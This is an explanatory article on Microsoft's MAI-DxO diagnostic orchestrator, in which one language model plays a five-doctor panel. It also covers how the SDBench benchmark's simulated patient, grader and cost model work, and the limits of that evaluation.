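# How Microsoft's MAI-DxO orchestrates a virtual panel of AI doctor agents

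## What MAI-DxO is and what sequential diagnosis means

MAI-DxO, short for Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, is a research system that makes a language model work through a medical case as a panel of five doctors. It begins with two or three sentences about a patient. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 52-year-old man in Argentina who has a fever, lungs that are failing to supply enough oxygen, cloudy patches on his lung scans, and an above-normal share of red cells in his blood (56.9%). The panel questions a simulated patient, orders tests, reads the results, argues over which diseases still fit, and eventually commits to one diagnosis. A second language model holds the rest of the case file and releases only what the panel requests. Every visit and test adds to a simulated bill in US dollars.

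Microsoft's researchers tested MAI-DxO on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, presented entirely as text. It diagnosed 83.2% of them correctly, compared with 36.1% for generalist doctors who could use reference works and the internet, according to results published in *Science* in October 2026. Antipov (2026), in a Russian report on the paper titled *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, points out that GPT-5, the underlying language model, achieves much of that lead on its own, without the panel.

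### Diagnosis one step at a time

Sequential diagnosis means reaching a diagnosis step by step, with each answer or test result shaping the next question or test. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) gives the example of a patient with a cough and a fever, whose doctor orders and reviews blood tests and a chest X-ray before feeling confident about diagnosing pneumonia. Throughout, the doctor keeps in mind a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings. For the cough and fever, the list might start with bronchitis and pneumonia, with a blood clot in the lung well below them. Asking whether the patient has recently taken a long flight takes a few seconds, and a yes could move the clot up the list.

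Doctors can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how new evidence changes the probability of a diagnosis, though they seldom do. In an invented example with only two possible conditions, a doctor puts pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 70% before an X-ray. A shadow appears on the film in 90% of patients with pneumonia and 5% of those with bronchitis. If the film shows a shadow, the probability of pneumonia rises to (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05), or about 89%. If the film is clear, it falls to about 4%. The new probability is the starting point for the next piece of evidence. It also helps the doctor decide what to do next, since after a clear film there is little reason to look for the bacterium that causes a pneumonia.

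Researchers turned this reasoning into software long before language models existed. Nori and colleagues trace this work from a 1968 program for kidney disease by G. Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett to later expert-level systems for pathology and trauma care, several of them by Eric Horvitz, who also co-wrote the MAI-DxO paper. Those systems never spread widely, largely because specialists had to supply the probabilities linking findings to diseases. MAI-DxO gets its estimates from a language model instead, which removes that labour but leaves no table of probabilities for outsiders to check.

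Most tests of medical AI leave out the sequential part of diagnosis. A question in the style of the US medical licensing exam puts the complaint, history, examination and test results into one paragraph and offers a set of answers. King and Nori write that AI models took about three years to reach near-perfect scores on such exams, and they argue that the scores overstate what the models can do because multiple-choice questions reward memorization. Another reason to discount the scores is that the question writer has already decided which facts matter, which is a large part of a diagnostician's job.

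Earlier studies, including work on Google's medical system AMIE, used harder cases from the same *New England Journal of Medicine* series but still gave the model a summary of the whole case and asked for a list of likely diagnoses. Existing medical AI is generally given everything at once in this way, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The paper *DxDirector*, on a rival system, similarly criticizes current models for typically relying on complete clinical information, when a real consultation often starts from one vague symptom. Before Microsoft's work, a 2024 benchmark based on short exam-style questions had required the model to ask for the facts, but it could only question the patient and could not order tests.

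A correct final diagnosis can hide weaker reasoning at earlier stages, as a study of 21 general-purpose models showed in April 2026. Arya Rao of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, who published the study in *JAMA Network Open*, gave the models 29 standardized cases in instalments and had each stage of the reasoning scored separately. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that they did worse at generating the differential, the list of possible diagnoses. This weakness may not matter in an exam, where the decisive result is already on the page. It matters more when the model has to choose its own tests, because it won't test for a disease that isn't on its list.

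### Three errors the design targets

Nori and colleagues name three weaknesses that exam-style tests can hide. Anchoring is clinging to a first impression after later findings count against it. Premature closure is settling on a diagnosis before the evidence supports it. Indiscriminate testing is ordering medical tests because they seem reasonable for that kind of patient, without asking whether any result would change the ranking of possible diagnoses.

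A case from the *Science* paper shows anchoring. According to 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese account of the paper, a patient had been falling repeatedly for months and had weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. Plain GPT-5 focused on nerve disease and on faults in the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as blood pressure. It kept ordering tests for these problems and finished with an explanation that combined several factors but missed the cause. Given the same case, MAI-DxO connected the gum and tooth problems with the patient's past gastric bypass surgery and low fruit intake. A blood test for vitamin C confirmed scurvy.

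A case in the 2025 preprint shows both anchoring and indiscriminate testing. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had become intoxicated by drinking hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, fixed on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain MRI and an EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), and reached a wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. With the panel, the first round of discussion raised the possibility of a toxin the patient had been exposed to in the hospital. The panel then asked a question about hand sanitizer, which in this simulation costs far less than a scan. The patient admitted drinking some, a toxic-alcohol test showed raised acetone, and the panel reached the correct diagnosis at a cost of $795.

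The developers chose both cases as illustrations. For the preprint, they read a variety of cases in which the panel and plain o3 disagreed, and reported that o3 "seemed to anchor on initial impressions" while the panel often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis. They did not quantify how often anchoring caused a wrong answer. For a language model, "anchoring" describes a pattern in the output, in which the model continues a line of inquiry when it should have changed it. This pattern does not establish that the underlying mechanism resembles the human bias of the same name.

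A design has to address premature closure and indiscriminate testing together, because a system that orders every test will rarely stop too soon, but one that economizes often will. Among the plain models of 2025, the more accurate ones also tended to run up larger bills. Nori and colleagues describe the weaker models' low spending as a false economy, because these models considered fewer diseases and so never ordered the tests that would have distinguished them. To address both problems, one of the panel's five roles argues against the leading diagnosis and another argues against expensive tests.

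### The language model and the software around it

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. Its input, called the prompt, can hold instructions as well as the facts of a case. Its weights are the numbers that store what it learned in training, and they stay fixed while people use the model. An agent is a language model run in a loop, where it takes an action, receives the outcome, and uses that outcome to choose its next action. For example, GPT-5 acts as an agent when it requests a blood count, reads the result, and uses it to decide what to request next.

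An orchestrator is software that structures calls to a language model, assigning roles, order and limits, without changing the model itself. King and Nori compare it to a conductor, which is fair as long as nobody pictures separate players. A single language model plays all five doctors, with a different task for each. The doctors share the same medical knowledge and the same gaps in it, unlike five real specialists who trained in different fields. But Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, a Ukrainian article that draws on TechCrunch's interviews, describes several AI agents acting as a board of doctors, and IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) uses much the same picture.

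The baseline for MAI-DxO is the same underlying model working on the same case with a short, plain prompt. In the preprint, this prompt describes the model as a diagnostic assistant, explains how to mark a question, a test order or a final diagnosis, and includes an instruction to gather enough information to reach an answer. It contains no panel roles, no mention of money, and no instruction to keep a ranked list of possible diagnoses or look for contrary evidence. Any difference in results therefore comes from MAI-DxO's instructions and structure.

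MAI-DxO does not change the weights of its underlying model. *DxDirector* describes the other approach, in which researchers train their own model to lead a diagnosis from the first complaint onwards. With MAI-DxO, a hospital could replace the underlying model without rebuilding the system, which Nori and colleagues suggest would spare health systems from chasing each new release. Leaving the weights unchanged also means that the orchestrator adds no medical knowledge beyond what its instructions contain. The system can still overfit, or suit its practice cases too well, because developers can keep adjusting a prompt until it fits those cases. The team therefore kept the 56 newest cases hidden from itself until the design was final.

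### From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5

Microsoft AI set up a consumer health group at the end of 2024. Its researchers developed and tuned the orchestrator mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then produced their main results with o3, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. Changing models was a modest test of whether the design would transfer to another model. The researchers released the work on 30 June 2025 as a preprint, a paper made public before journal review, together with King and Nori's post. A later version of the preprint is dated 1 September 2025.

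Nori and colleagues ran the baseline on fifteen models, including OpenAI models from GPT-3.5-turbo to o3, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok, Meta's Llama and DeepSeek-R1. They reported gains from that first version of the panel in all six model families. King and Nori described MAI-DxO at the time as a research demonstration that was neither approved for clinical use nor available to the public.

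The *Science* paper followed on 22 October 2026 under almost the same title, "Sequential diagnosis with language models", and Microsoft AI announced it the same day in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). All fifteen authors work at Microsoft. The main tests now used GPT-5. The researchers also tested models from Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek, but Сизов reports that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, served as a further check on whether a panel still helps when the underlying model improves.

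The basic design carried over from one version to the other. 字母榜, describing the *Science* paper, lists the same division of labour among five doctors and the same limit of three tests per round as the preprint. The preprint provides the wording of the baseline prompt, the hand-sanitizer case and a full transcript of a consultation from June 2025. The *Science* paper adds the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 results, the scurvy case and a second set of 325 cases from emergency departments. The human doctors in the 2025 study had to work without search engines or other outside help, while those in the main 2026 comparison could use reference materials. Because the underlying model and the rules for the doctors both changed, the difference between a 2025 figure and a 2026 figure does not measure how much the panel itself improved.

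## How the simulated patient answers and how diagnoses are graded

MAI-DxO questions a simulated patient played by another language model, called the Gatekeeper. Microsoft's researchers built this model for the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), which turns written cases into consultations that a doctor or an AI system can work through. The Gatekeeper also answers for the laboratory, the radiology department and whoever takes the biopsy. Another language model, the Judge, grades the final diagnosis, and a program adds up the cost of the consultation. MAI-DxO's scores depend on how well these parts work. For example, a Gatekeeper that gave hints would raise accuracy without any improvement in reasoning.

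### From journal article to consultation

The original cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s write-ups of clinicopathological conferences at Massachusetts General Hospital, where an expert reasons through a difficult case in front of colleagues before learning the answer, which often comes from a tissue sample. Nori and colleagues took 304 consecutive cases published between 2017 and 2025, so they could not pick the ones that suited their system. All the patients were ill, with diagnoses ranging from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a rare tumor.

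Each article is several pages long, and the consultation opens with two or three sentences of it. Some openings contain only symptoms, such as one about a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, which antimicrobial drugs have not helped. Others include some findings from the investigation. The opening of a case published on 26 June 2025 describes a breathless and swollen 63-year-old woman and already mentions thickened soft tissue around her heart and blood vessels and at the back of her abdomen.

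From there, the doctor or AI system can ask in its own words about the patient's history or physical examination, order tests by name, or commit to a diagnosis, which it can do only once.

In the 2025 version, the Gatekeeper was o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model with access to the whole article, including the final diagnosis. Physicians devised its rules, which allowed it to release only what a clinician could properly learn from the question or test in hand. It did not interpret results, offer an opinion on the diagnosis or give hints, and it politely refused vague requests. A request for "blood work" was too broad, so a doctor who wanted a blood count had to order one specifically. Scans stayed hidden until someone ordered them. The strictest rule covered pathognomonic findings, which are so characteristic of one disease that they settle the diagnosis. The Gatekeeper released those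 only in reply to the exact test that would reveal them.

The simulated patient's replies read like medical notes. When MAI-DxO asked the 63-year-old woman to describe her main problems in her own words, the answer included "orthopnea requiring three pillows", meaning she could not breathe comfortably lying flat. Few patients talk like that. Real patients also forget things, misunderstand questions and leave out what embarrasses them. Nori and colleagues describe the Gatekeeper as an "oracle" about the patient and did not try to measure empathy or other conversational skills. SDBench therefore tests whether a system asks the right questions, but it hardly tests whether the system could get truthful answers from a frightened patient.

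In the woman's consultation, MAI-DxO also got the results of three expensive tests for the cost of asking a question. It asked whether she had had any scans in recent months and what they had shown, and the Gatekeeper replied with detailed findings from an abdominal CT, an MRI and a chest CT. This breaks no rule, since a real doctor would look up old scans too.

### Why the Gatekeeper invents results

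In early trials with doctors and language models, a significant share of requests were for details that the published case did not mention. The Gatekeeper at first answered these with "Not Available", but Nori and colleagues found that this answer was itself a clue.

A published case mostly records the tests that the patient's doctors ordered on the way to the right diagnosis. Whether a request returns a real result or "Not Available" therefore suggests whether those doctors ordered the test. A system could learn to drop a possible diagnosis merely because the article had no data on it. The "Not Available" replies also discouraged sound lines of inquiry that the original doctors happened not to follow.

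The team changed the Gatekeeper to make up a realistic result whenever the file lacks one. The result's numbers and descriptions have to fit the rest of the case, and nothing marks it as invented. Nori, Daswani and colleagues report in *SDBench*, the web page for the benchmark's public release, that the 2026 version still works this way.

Synthetic findings can make up much of a consultation. In the 2025 preprint's transcript for the 63-year-old woman, which labels every reply as real or synthetic, 12 of the 21 replies to MAI-DxO's questions and tests were synthetic. MAI-DxO never saw the labels. This is a single case, and some of the 12 probably mix invented details with facts from the article, but it shows how much the simulated patient can differ from the published one.

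### Whether invented results point to the answer

One objection is that the Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it makes up a result, since the result has to fit the case and the case includes the diagnosis.

The woman had Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare disorder in which immune cells called histiocytes build up in bones and organs. MAI-DxO initially ranked IgG4-related disease first. That disease often raises blood levels of the antibody IgG4, so MAI-DxO ordered an IgG4 test. The article had no such result, so the Gatekeeper invented one of 62 milligrams per deciliter, within the normal range of 4 to 86. MAI-DxO then moved Erdheim-Chester disease to the top of its list and IgG4-related disease down to third.

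Next it ordered a biopsy of the tissue around the kidney and X-rays of the leg bones. It had already noted the findings it was looking for: foamy histiocytes with a particular staining pattern, and hardening in the shafts of the long bones on both sides. The Gatekeeper invented both results, and both matched those findings. Only the last test in that request, for a mutation in the BRAF gene, returned a real result from the article. It was positive, which supported the same diagnosis.

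A defender of the method would reply that the woman had Erdheim-Chester disease, so a real X-ray would probably have shown hardened bone. Tests are supposed to point to the disease the patient has, and a Gatekeeper that returned random results would be no fairer. MAI-DxO also had to identify the disease as a possibility before it could order the tests that confirmed it. The synthetic biopsy may also be close to the truth. The real BRAF report describes staining in the patient's histiocytes, so her doctors must have taken a tissue sample from somewhere.

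That answers part of the objection, but real tests are also sometimes wrong. Suppose a test detects a disease in 80% of the people who have it. Among 100 such patients, a real laboratory would return 20 false negatives, and some of those would mislead the doctor. A Gatekeeper that always gave the textbook result would return none, so its replies as a whole would be too helpful even if each one looked reasonable on its own.

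Nori and colleagues checked for leaks by having a panel of physicians review 508 replies, some real and some synthetic. The reviewers looked for clues to the diagnosis, findings from tests that nobody had ordered, interpretation that went beyond the result, and findings that identify a single disease released too early. They flagged eight replies as possible problems but, after discussing them as a group, judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

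The check is good evidence against crude leaks, such as a blood test result that names the disease, but it doesn't rule them out. Finding no leaks in 508 replies is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6% per reply, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, about 12% of consultations with 21 replies would contain a leak. Both figures are upper limits, and they assume that the reviewers would have recognized every leak they saw.

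The review is much weaker evidence that the results are not too tidy. The bone X-ray would have passed on all four counts, because MAI-DxO had ordered it and the reply described only what the film showed. To detect this bias, researchers could hide real results from the Gatekeeper, have it invent replacements, and compare how often the real and invented results favor the true diagnosis. They could also run the same cases with a Gatekeeper that is not given the diagnosis. The preprint reports neither experiment.

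Doctors, plain language models and MAI-DxO all question the same kind of Gatekeeper, so any bias helps all of them to some extent, though not necessarily equally. It would most help whoever most often thinks of the right disease and orders a specific test that the original doctors never recorded. MAI-DxO's instructions push it towards such tests, so tidy synthetic findings could account for some of its lead, but the 2025 data don't show how much.

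### How the Judge marks a diagnosis

Two doctors can describe the same illness in different words, so a simple text comparison would mark many good answers wrong. The Judge in the 2025 version was OpenAI's o3, which had the whole case file and a scoring guide written by physicians. It scored each proposed diagnosis from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the published one on the disease itself, its cause, its place in the body, and how specific and complete the answer was. The examples below are invented and assume that the published diagnosis is infective endocarditis, an infection of the heart's inner lining, caused by the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*.

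| Score | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clinically identical, or correct and more specific | *Staphylococcus aureus* endocarditis |
| 4 | Right disease, with a secondary detail missing or slightly wrong | Bacterial endocarditis |
| 3 | Right general category, with a major error | Fungal endocarditis |
| 2 | Only a superficial resemblance | A viral infection of the heart muscle |
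| 1 | No meaningful overlap | Kidney stones |

A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, a cutoff based on how the diagnosis would affect treatment. "Bacterial endocarditis" omits the species, but Nori and colleagues reason that a doctor would manage the patient in largely the same way. "Fungal endocarditis" names the right kind of illness but would lead to the wrong drugs. An answer also drops to 3 if it adds an unrelated disease to the correct one, which stops a system from improving its chances by listing several diseases.

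To test the Judge, Microsoft's in-house physicians marked 112 diagnoses, one from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and one from a human doctor for each of 56 cases. The researchers reduced every score to correct or incorrect and measured the Judge's agreement with the physicians using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'.

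The kappa of 0.70 makes the agreement between the Judge and the physicians look weaker than it is, because a few disagreements lower kappa sharply when almost every answer is correct. Suppose both mark 90% of answers as correct. They would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the answers. If they actually agreed on 53 of 56, or 94.6%, kappa would be (0.946 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.70.

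The physicians disagreed with the Judge five times, and in four of those cases they thought it had been too strict. This eases the concern that the Judge inflated scores. The sample is small, though, and if all four strict marks had fallen in one group of 56 answers, they would have lowered that group's accuracy by about seven percentage points. The physicians also worked for Microsoft, whose system they were grading. In many of these runs, o3 both graded the answers and was the model being tested, so outside physicians could have provided a more convincing check.

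### How the program prices a consultation

SDBench estimates what each consultation would have cost in the United States. If tests had no price, the safest strategy would be to order every available scan and biopsy. Nori and colleagues also use this cost as a rough stand-in for other burdens of testing, such as delay and invasiveness.

A physician visit costs a fixed $300. Consecutive questions count as one visit, which ends when the system orders a test. MAI-DxO asked the 63-year-old woman 15 questions over three rounds before ordering its first test, so all 15 together cost $300.

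To price a test, a language model translates the order into Current Procedural Terminology codes, the standard billing codes for American doctors and hospitals. A complex order can need several codes. The order for the woman's biopsy, for instance, included a CT scan to guide the needle, the sampling itself, examination under a microscope and five laboratory stains. The program then looks up each code in a 2023 price table that a large US health system published under federal price transparency rules. It found matching codes for more than 98% of tests, and a language model guessed the price of the rest.

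The total leaves out the time doctors spend writing reports, machine upkeep, the patient's travel and the cost of running the AI, which was about $0.15 per case for o3 in 2025. Prices differ between hospitals and insurers, and Nori and colleagues call their figures first-order approximations. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) says the figures do not represent hospital spending or savings in practice. They are more useful for comparing systems, since the same price list applies to each. Even in such comparisons, the total counts the price of a biopsy near the kidney but not the risk of bleeding.

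### Recent cases and the problem of memory

A language model might do well on a published case because its training data included the answer. The *New England Journal of Medicine* keeps its cases behind a paywall, but some could still have entered training data, directly or through other people's summaries. A model that recognized the opening sentences could order the confirmatory test at once and appear to have reasoned its way to it.

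The 56 hidden cases help check for memorization as well as overfitting. They date from 2024 and 2025, and most appeared after the 2025 models' training data ended. The other 248 were available to the team as it refined the design. MAI-DxO did about as well on the hidden cases as on the older ones, and it kept its advantage over the plain models. AI systems tended to score higher on the 56 than on the full 304. Memorization should have produced better results on the older cases, although the newer ones may have been easier.

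The 63-year-old woman's case is a cleaner example because the team ran MAI-DxO on it the day the journal published it, so the underlying model could not have learned the answer in training. The consultation still included the synthetic biopsy and X-rays that matched her disease, so testing on new cases guards against memorization but not leakage.

This protection weakens with newer models. A case from early 2025 appeared after o3's training data ended, but it may not have appeared after the training data for the much newer GPT-5.5 ended. The public release also divides the cases differently, into training, validation and test sets, and published results combine validation and test. Developers normally use a validation set to choose between designs and leave the test set alone until the end. A combined score may therefore include cases that influenced the design, which makes it a less strict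 test than a score on the hidden cases alone.

### The emergency cases and the public code

The *Science* paper adds 325 cases from emergency departments. IT之家 says they come from MIMIC-IV-ED and describes them as common reasons for an emergency visit in the United States. MIMIC-IV-ED is a research database of emergency visits in Boston between 2011 and 2019. It is large enough that an unrelated study of frailty, *Evaluation of the FI-Lab, a laboratory-based, automated frailty index for acute care* (Rockwood, 2026), used 227,736 of its visits.

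These cases bring SDBench closer to everyday medicine, and they differ from the journal cases in form as well as difficulty. On the release page, Nori and colleagues describe them as de-identified hospital records that resemble discharge summaries, which doctors write when a patient leaves. A journal case usually ends with strong proof of the diagnosis, because its authors chose it for teaching. A discharge summary gives the conclusion that hospital staff reached at the time, which is sometimes wrong, so the Judge can measure only whether a system agrees with the record. A summary may also omit many of the tests that a curious diagnostician would order, and the Gatekeeper then has to invent more results. Models are less likely to have memorized these cases, because researchers must complete training and sign an agreement to see the records.

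The Gatekeeper and Judge have had the same duties since 2025, and the threshold for a correct diagnosis has not changed. In the public version, the user chooses a configuration that fixes both roles, then adds the system to be tested. That system uses GPT-5 by default, but the release page lists no model for the Gatekeeper or Judge. Scores from different configurations are not strictly comparable, because a different Gatekeeper may invent different test results and a different Judge may grade more harshly.

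In 2025 the team was still exploring whether it could make SDBench public. When the *Science* paper appeared, Microsoft promised researchers the evaluation code and the method for estimating costs, according to 박 (2026) in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The release includes the code and prompts for the Gatekeeper, the Judge and the baseline, plus a separate step that estimates costs after the evaluation. Outsiders can therefore rerun the baseline or test a rival system, but the release does not list the code for MAI-DxO's panel, so they would have to rebuild its five doctor agents from the published descriptions.

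The cases are harder to obtain than the code. Users need a license from the *New England Journal of Medicine* for the journal set, and approval from PhysioNet, a repository of medical research data, for the emergency set. Only five cases are open to everyone. They are entirely fictional, and Microsoft provides them for trying out the software, not for reporting results. A group with access to the full sets could remove the diagnosis from the Gatekeeper's file, run the baseline again, and see how far its accuracy falls.

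## Five doctor roles played by one language model

In each run of MAI-DxO, a single language model plays all five doctors. Nori and colleagues state this in the 2025 preprint, and 字母榜 reports the same for the *Science* version. When the system runs on o3, for example, o3 writes the list of possible diseases, the objections to that list and the comments on cost.

The researchers ran the panel on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, but they tested each model separately, so Gemini, for example, played all five doctors in its own runs. Some press accounts suggest instead that the rival models worked as a committee. *Microsoft's new AI tool may be four times better at detecting disease*, for example, describes the system as querying leading models from all five companies.

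Other accounts describe the doctors incorrectly. 2 Minute Medicine refers to five specialized agents, and 박 to several AI doctors who each propose a diagnosis, although only one of the five roles ranks diagnoses. Mikhail (2025) wrote in *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases four times* that Microsoft trained MAI-DxO on the US medical licensing exam, but the orchestrator involves no training of its own.

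### Role-play, separate agents and votes

An "AI panel" can mean several arrangements, which differ in how independent the opinions are. In role-play, one model writes every doctor's part, often in a single stretch of text, so each doctor's remarks become input for the next. With separate agents, the software calls the model once for each doctor and gives each call its own instructions and context (the text the model works from), so it can hide each agent's view from the others until all have answered. A vote among different models makes the opinions more independent still, because each model has its own weights and training.

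One model supplies the opinions of all five doctors in MAI-DxO, but the preprint is less clear about whether they share a context. It describes their debate as a deliberation between "sets of agents with defined roles", which could mean separate calls. In the one published transcript, however, the panel's comments on each test order form a single compact note, with a summary of the leading diagnoses followed by labelled lines for three of the doctors. The later lines respond to what comes before them. Nori and colleagues explicitly describe only one component, an optional budget tracker, as a separate call. A shared context would matter for Dr. Challenger, the role that argues against the leading diagnosis, because its input would already include the case for that diagnosis.

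The version of MAI-DxO closest to a vote is the ensemble, which runs several complete panels on the same case and then has another panel choose the best of their diagnoses. In the main 2025 results, o3 played every doctor on every panel, so the ensemble combined repeated attempts by one model.

The panel also divides work differently from a hospital team, with no cardiologist or cancer specialist. Nori and colleagues argue that human medicine splits into specialties because nobody can master all of it, whereas the strongest language models already combine a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth. If that is right, a virtual cardiologist would add little. But a model may skip steps of reasoning even when it has the relevant knowledge, so the five roles divide up those steps, such as listing possible diagnoses and looking for contrary evidence.

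### What each doctor does

**Dr. Hypothesis** keeps the differential diagnosis by ranking the three most likely conditions and revising the order after each new finding. In the consultation with the 63-year-old woman who turned out to have Erdheim-Chester disease, the first printed list appears after she has answered 15 questions. It ranks IgG4-related disease first, Erdheim-Chester disease second and lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, third. After her IgG4 level comes back normal, Dr. Hypothesis moves IgG4-related disease to third, which puts Erdheim-Chester disease first and lymphoma second.

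IgG4-related disease, previously the leading diagnosis, stayed on the list, which was sensible because some patients with the disease have normal levels of the antibody. Keeping the less likely diagnoses in writing guards against premature closure. In the hand-sanitizer case, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a poison because the patient had fallen ill while already in the hospital. The drawback of listing only three diagnoses is that a fourth drops out of the record, and the panel will test for it only if the model proposes it again.

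**Dr. Test-Chooser** selects up to three tests per round, which should be those that best separate the leading diagnoses. This is the main defense against indiscriminate testing. 字母榜 explains that a test has limited value if neither a positive nor a negative result would help decide between two diseases that fit the symptoms. The woman's leg X-rays, for example, are a useful test because lymphoma seldom causes the bone hardening typical of Erdheim-Chester disease.

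Her first set of blood tests follows the rule less closely. The IgG4 test could separate the top two diseases, but the panel also ordered two measures of inflammation, and a blood count with a chemistry panel as a "safety-net" for kidney and liver problems. Neither reason it gave for these extra tests was to tell the three diseases apart. Many doctors would have ordered them anyway, since they are cheap and use the same blood sample. The limit of three applies to orders, so it allows more than three tests. The blood count and chemistry panel together counted as one order, as did the biopsy with its five stains.

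**Dr. Challenger** is the devil's advocate. Its instructions are to point out when the panel may be anchoring on a first impression, raise evidence that contradicts the leading diagnosis, and propose tests that could disprove it. In 字母榜's example, based on the scurvy case, Dr. Challenger should keep the discussion open if a diagnosis explains a patient's weak legs but not the bleeding gums.

In the woman's case, Dr. Challenger said that bone disease would make Erdheim-Chester disease the leading diagnosis, but conceded that the IgG4 test should come first because it was quicker and cheaper. In the next round, it said that signs of lymphoma in the biopsy would overturn the new leading diagnosis. Both comments are useful because they specify in advance which result should change the panel's leading diagnosis, and the first names the correct disease.

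They are also rather mild. By the time of the first comment, the woman had reported central diabetes insipidus, a hormone disorder that makes people pass large amounts of urine. It is a well-known feature of Erdheim-Chester disease and a much less common one of IgG4-related disease, so it counted against the leading diagnosis. The panel had asked about the disorder directly, but the printed note does not mention it.

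**Dr. Stewardship** tries to limit costs. It argues for a cheaper test when one would be just as informative, and it can veto an expensive test that is unlikely to reveal much. Nori and colleagues report that in practice the role made the panel consider whether it could get the same information for less, often by asking the patient. It did not reject expensive tests outright.

Dr. Stewardship approved both of the woman's test orders. In its comments, it mostly confirmed that the orders contained no duplicates and stayed within the limit of three, which is closer to clerical checking than to weighing the tests' value. The standard version of the panel has no budget tracker and gives the role no price list, so when it calls a test low-cost, it relies on what the underlying model learned about prices in training.

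**Dr. Checklist** checks that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent. Software gets these wrong more often than doctors do. For example, the Gatekeeper refuses an order for "blood work", and a panel that ranks lymphoma as the most likely diagnosis should not order a test that only makes sense for kidney stones. Dr. Checklist's work does not appear in the transcript, so a reader cannot tell whether it corrected anything.

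After reading selected cases, Nori and colleagues credit Dr. Hypothesis's list and Dr. Challenger's opposition for the panel's readiness to change direction. The preprint contains no experiment that removes one role at a time, so it does not show whether the panel would have done just as well without Dr. Challenger or without Dr. Checklist.

### What "Bayesian" updating means here

According to the preprint, Dr. Hypothesis updates its probabilities "in a Bayesian manner". For three diseases, Bayes' rule multiplies each disease's probability before the test by the chance of the test result in someone who has that disease, then divides each product by the sum of the three products.

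The table applies the rule to the woman's normal IgG4 result. The percentages are invented for illustration, and the calculation assumes she has one of the three diseases.

| Disease | Probability before | Chance of a normal IgG4 result | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IgG4-related disease | 50% | 20% | 0.10 | 18% |
| Erdheim-Chester disease | 30% | 90% | 0.27 | 49% |
| Lymphoma | 20% | 90% | 0.18 | 33% |

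The products add up to 0.55, so the new probability of Erdheim-Chester disease is 0.27 / 0.55, or 49%. The new order matches the one in the transcript.

That match does not show that the model did this calculation. The transcript ranks the diagnoses before and after the result but gives no probabilities, and many different sets of numbers would fit those rankings. If the panel had initially put IgG4-related disease at 80%, Erdheim-Chester disease at 12% and lymphoma at 8%, the same normal result would have left IgG4-related disease in first place at 47%. A reader can infer from the change in order that the model gave the result a lot of weight, but not whether it gave the right amount.

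Nori and colleagues do not describe any step in which software multiplies probabilities. The underlying model writes the new ranking as text, so "Bayesian" is best read as a description of what the role should do: start from the previous ranking, consider how well each disease predicts the new finding, and adjust. The model may produce numbers in reasoning that the transcript leaves out. The panel commits to a diagnosis only when its certainty passes a threshold, which implies that it estimates certainty in some way, but the preprint does not give the threshold or explain how the panel measures certainty.

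Without the numbers, outsiders cannot check whether the panel's confidence is justified, for example whether diagnoses assigned an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. They also cannot tell how the panel handles two well-known traps in this kind of reasoning.

A short list of diseases may not include the one the patient has. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the three listed diseases together have a probability of 90% and all others have 10%. The doctor then discovers a finding that occurs in 5% of patients with any of the listed diseases but in 60% of patients with other diseases. The probability that the answer is missing from the list rises from 10% to (0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.05), or 57%. A doctor who only reranked the three diseases would miss this. Bleeding gums would be such a finding if the list contained only nerve diseases.

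The other mistake is counting the same evidence twice. The woman's two inflammation tests, the erythrocyte sedimentation rate and C-reactive protein, were both high. Suppose each high result is three times as likely with one disease as with another. Multiplying the two would give nine to one, but the tests largely measure the same thing, so the true figure could be little more than three to one. A language model that reads both results together may allow for the overlap, as an experienced doctor would, but a ranked list doesn't show whether it did.

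### Why the list is written down

An April 2026 study by Arya Rao and colleagues found that 21 models were better at final diagnoses than at differentials, which is a reason to make a model list the possible diagnoses. HealthDay reports that the study's main measure, the PrIME-LLM score, covers five areas of clinical reasoning and counts differential diagnosis and diagnostic testing separately. A model therefore cannot earn a high score on its final answers alone. According to M3 Global Research, the models tended to settle on one diagnosis while several were still possible.

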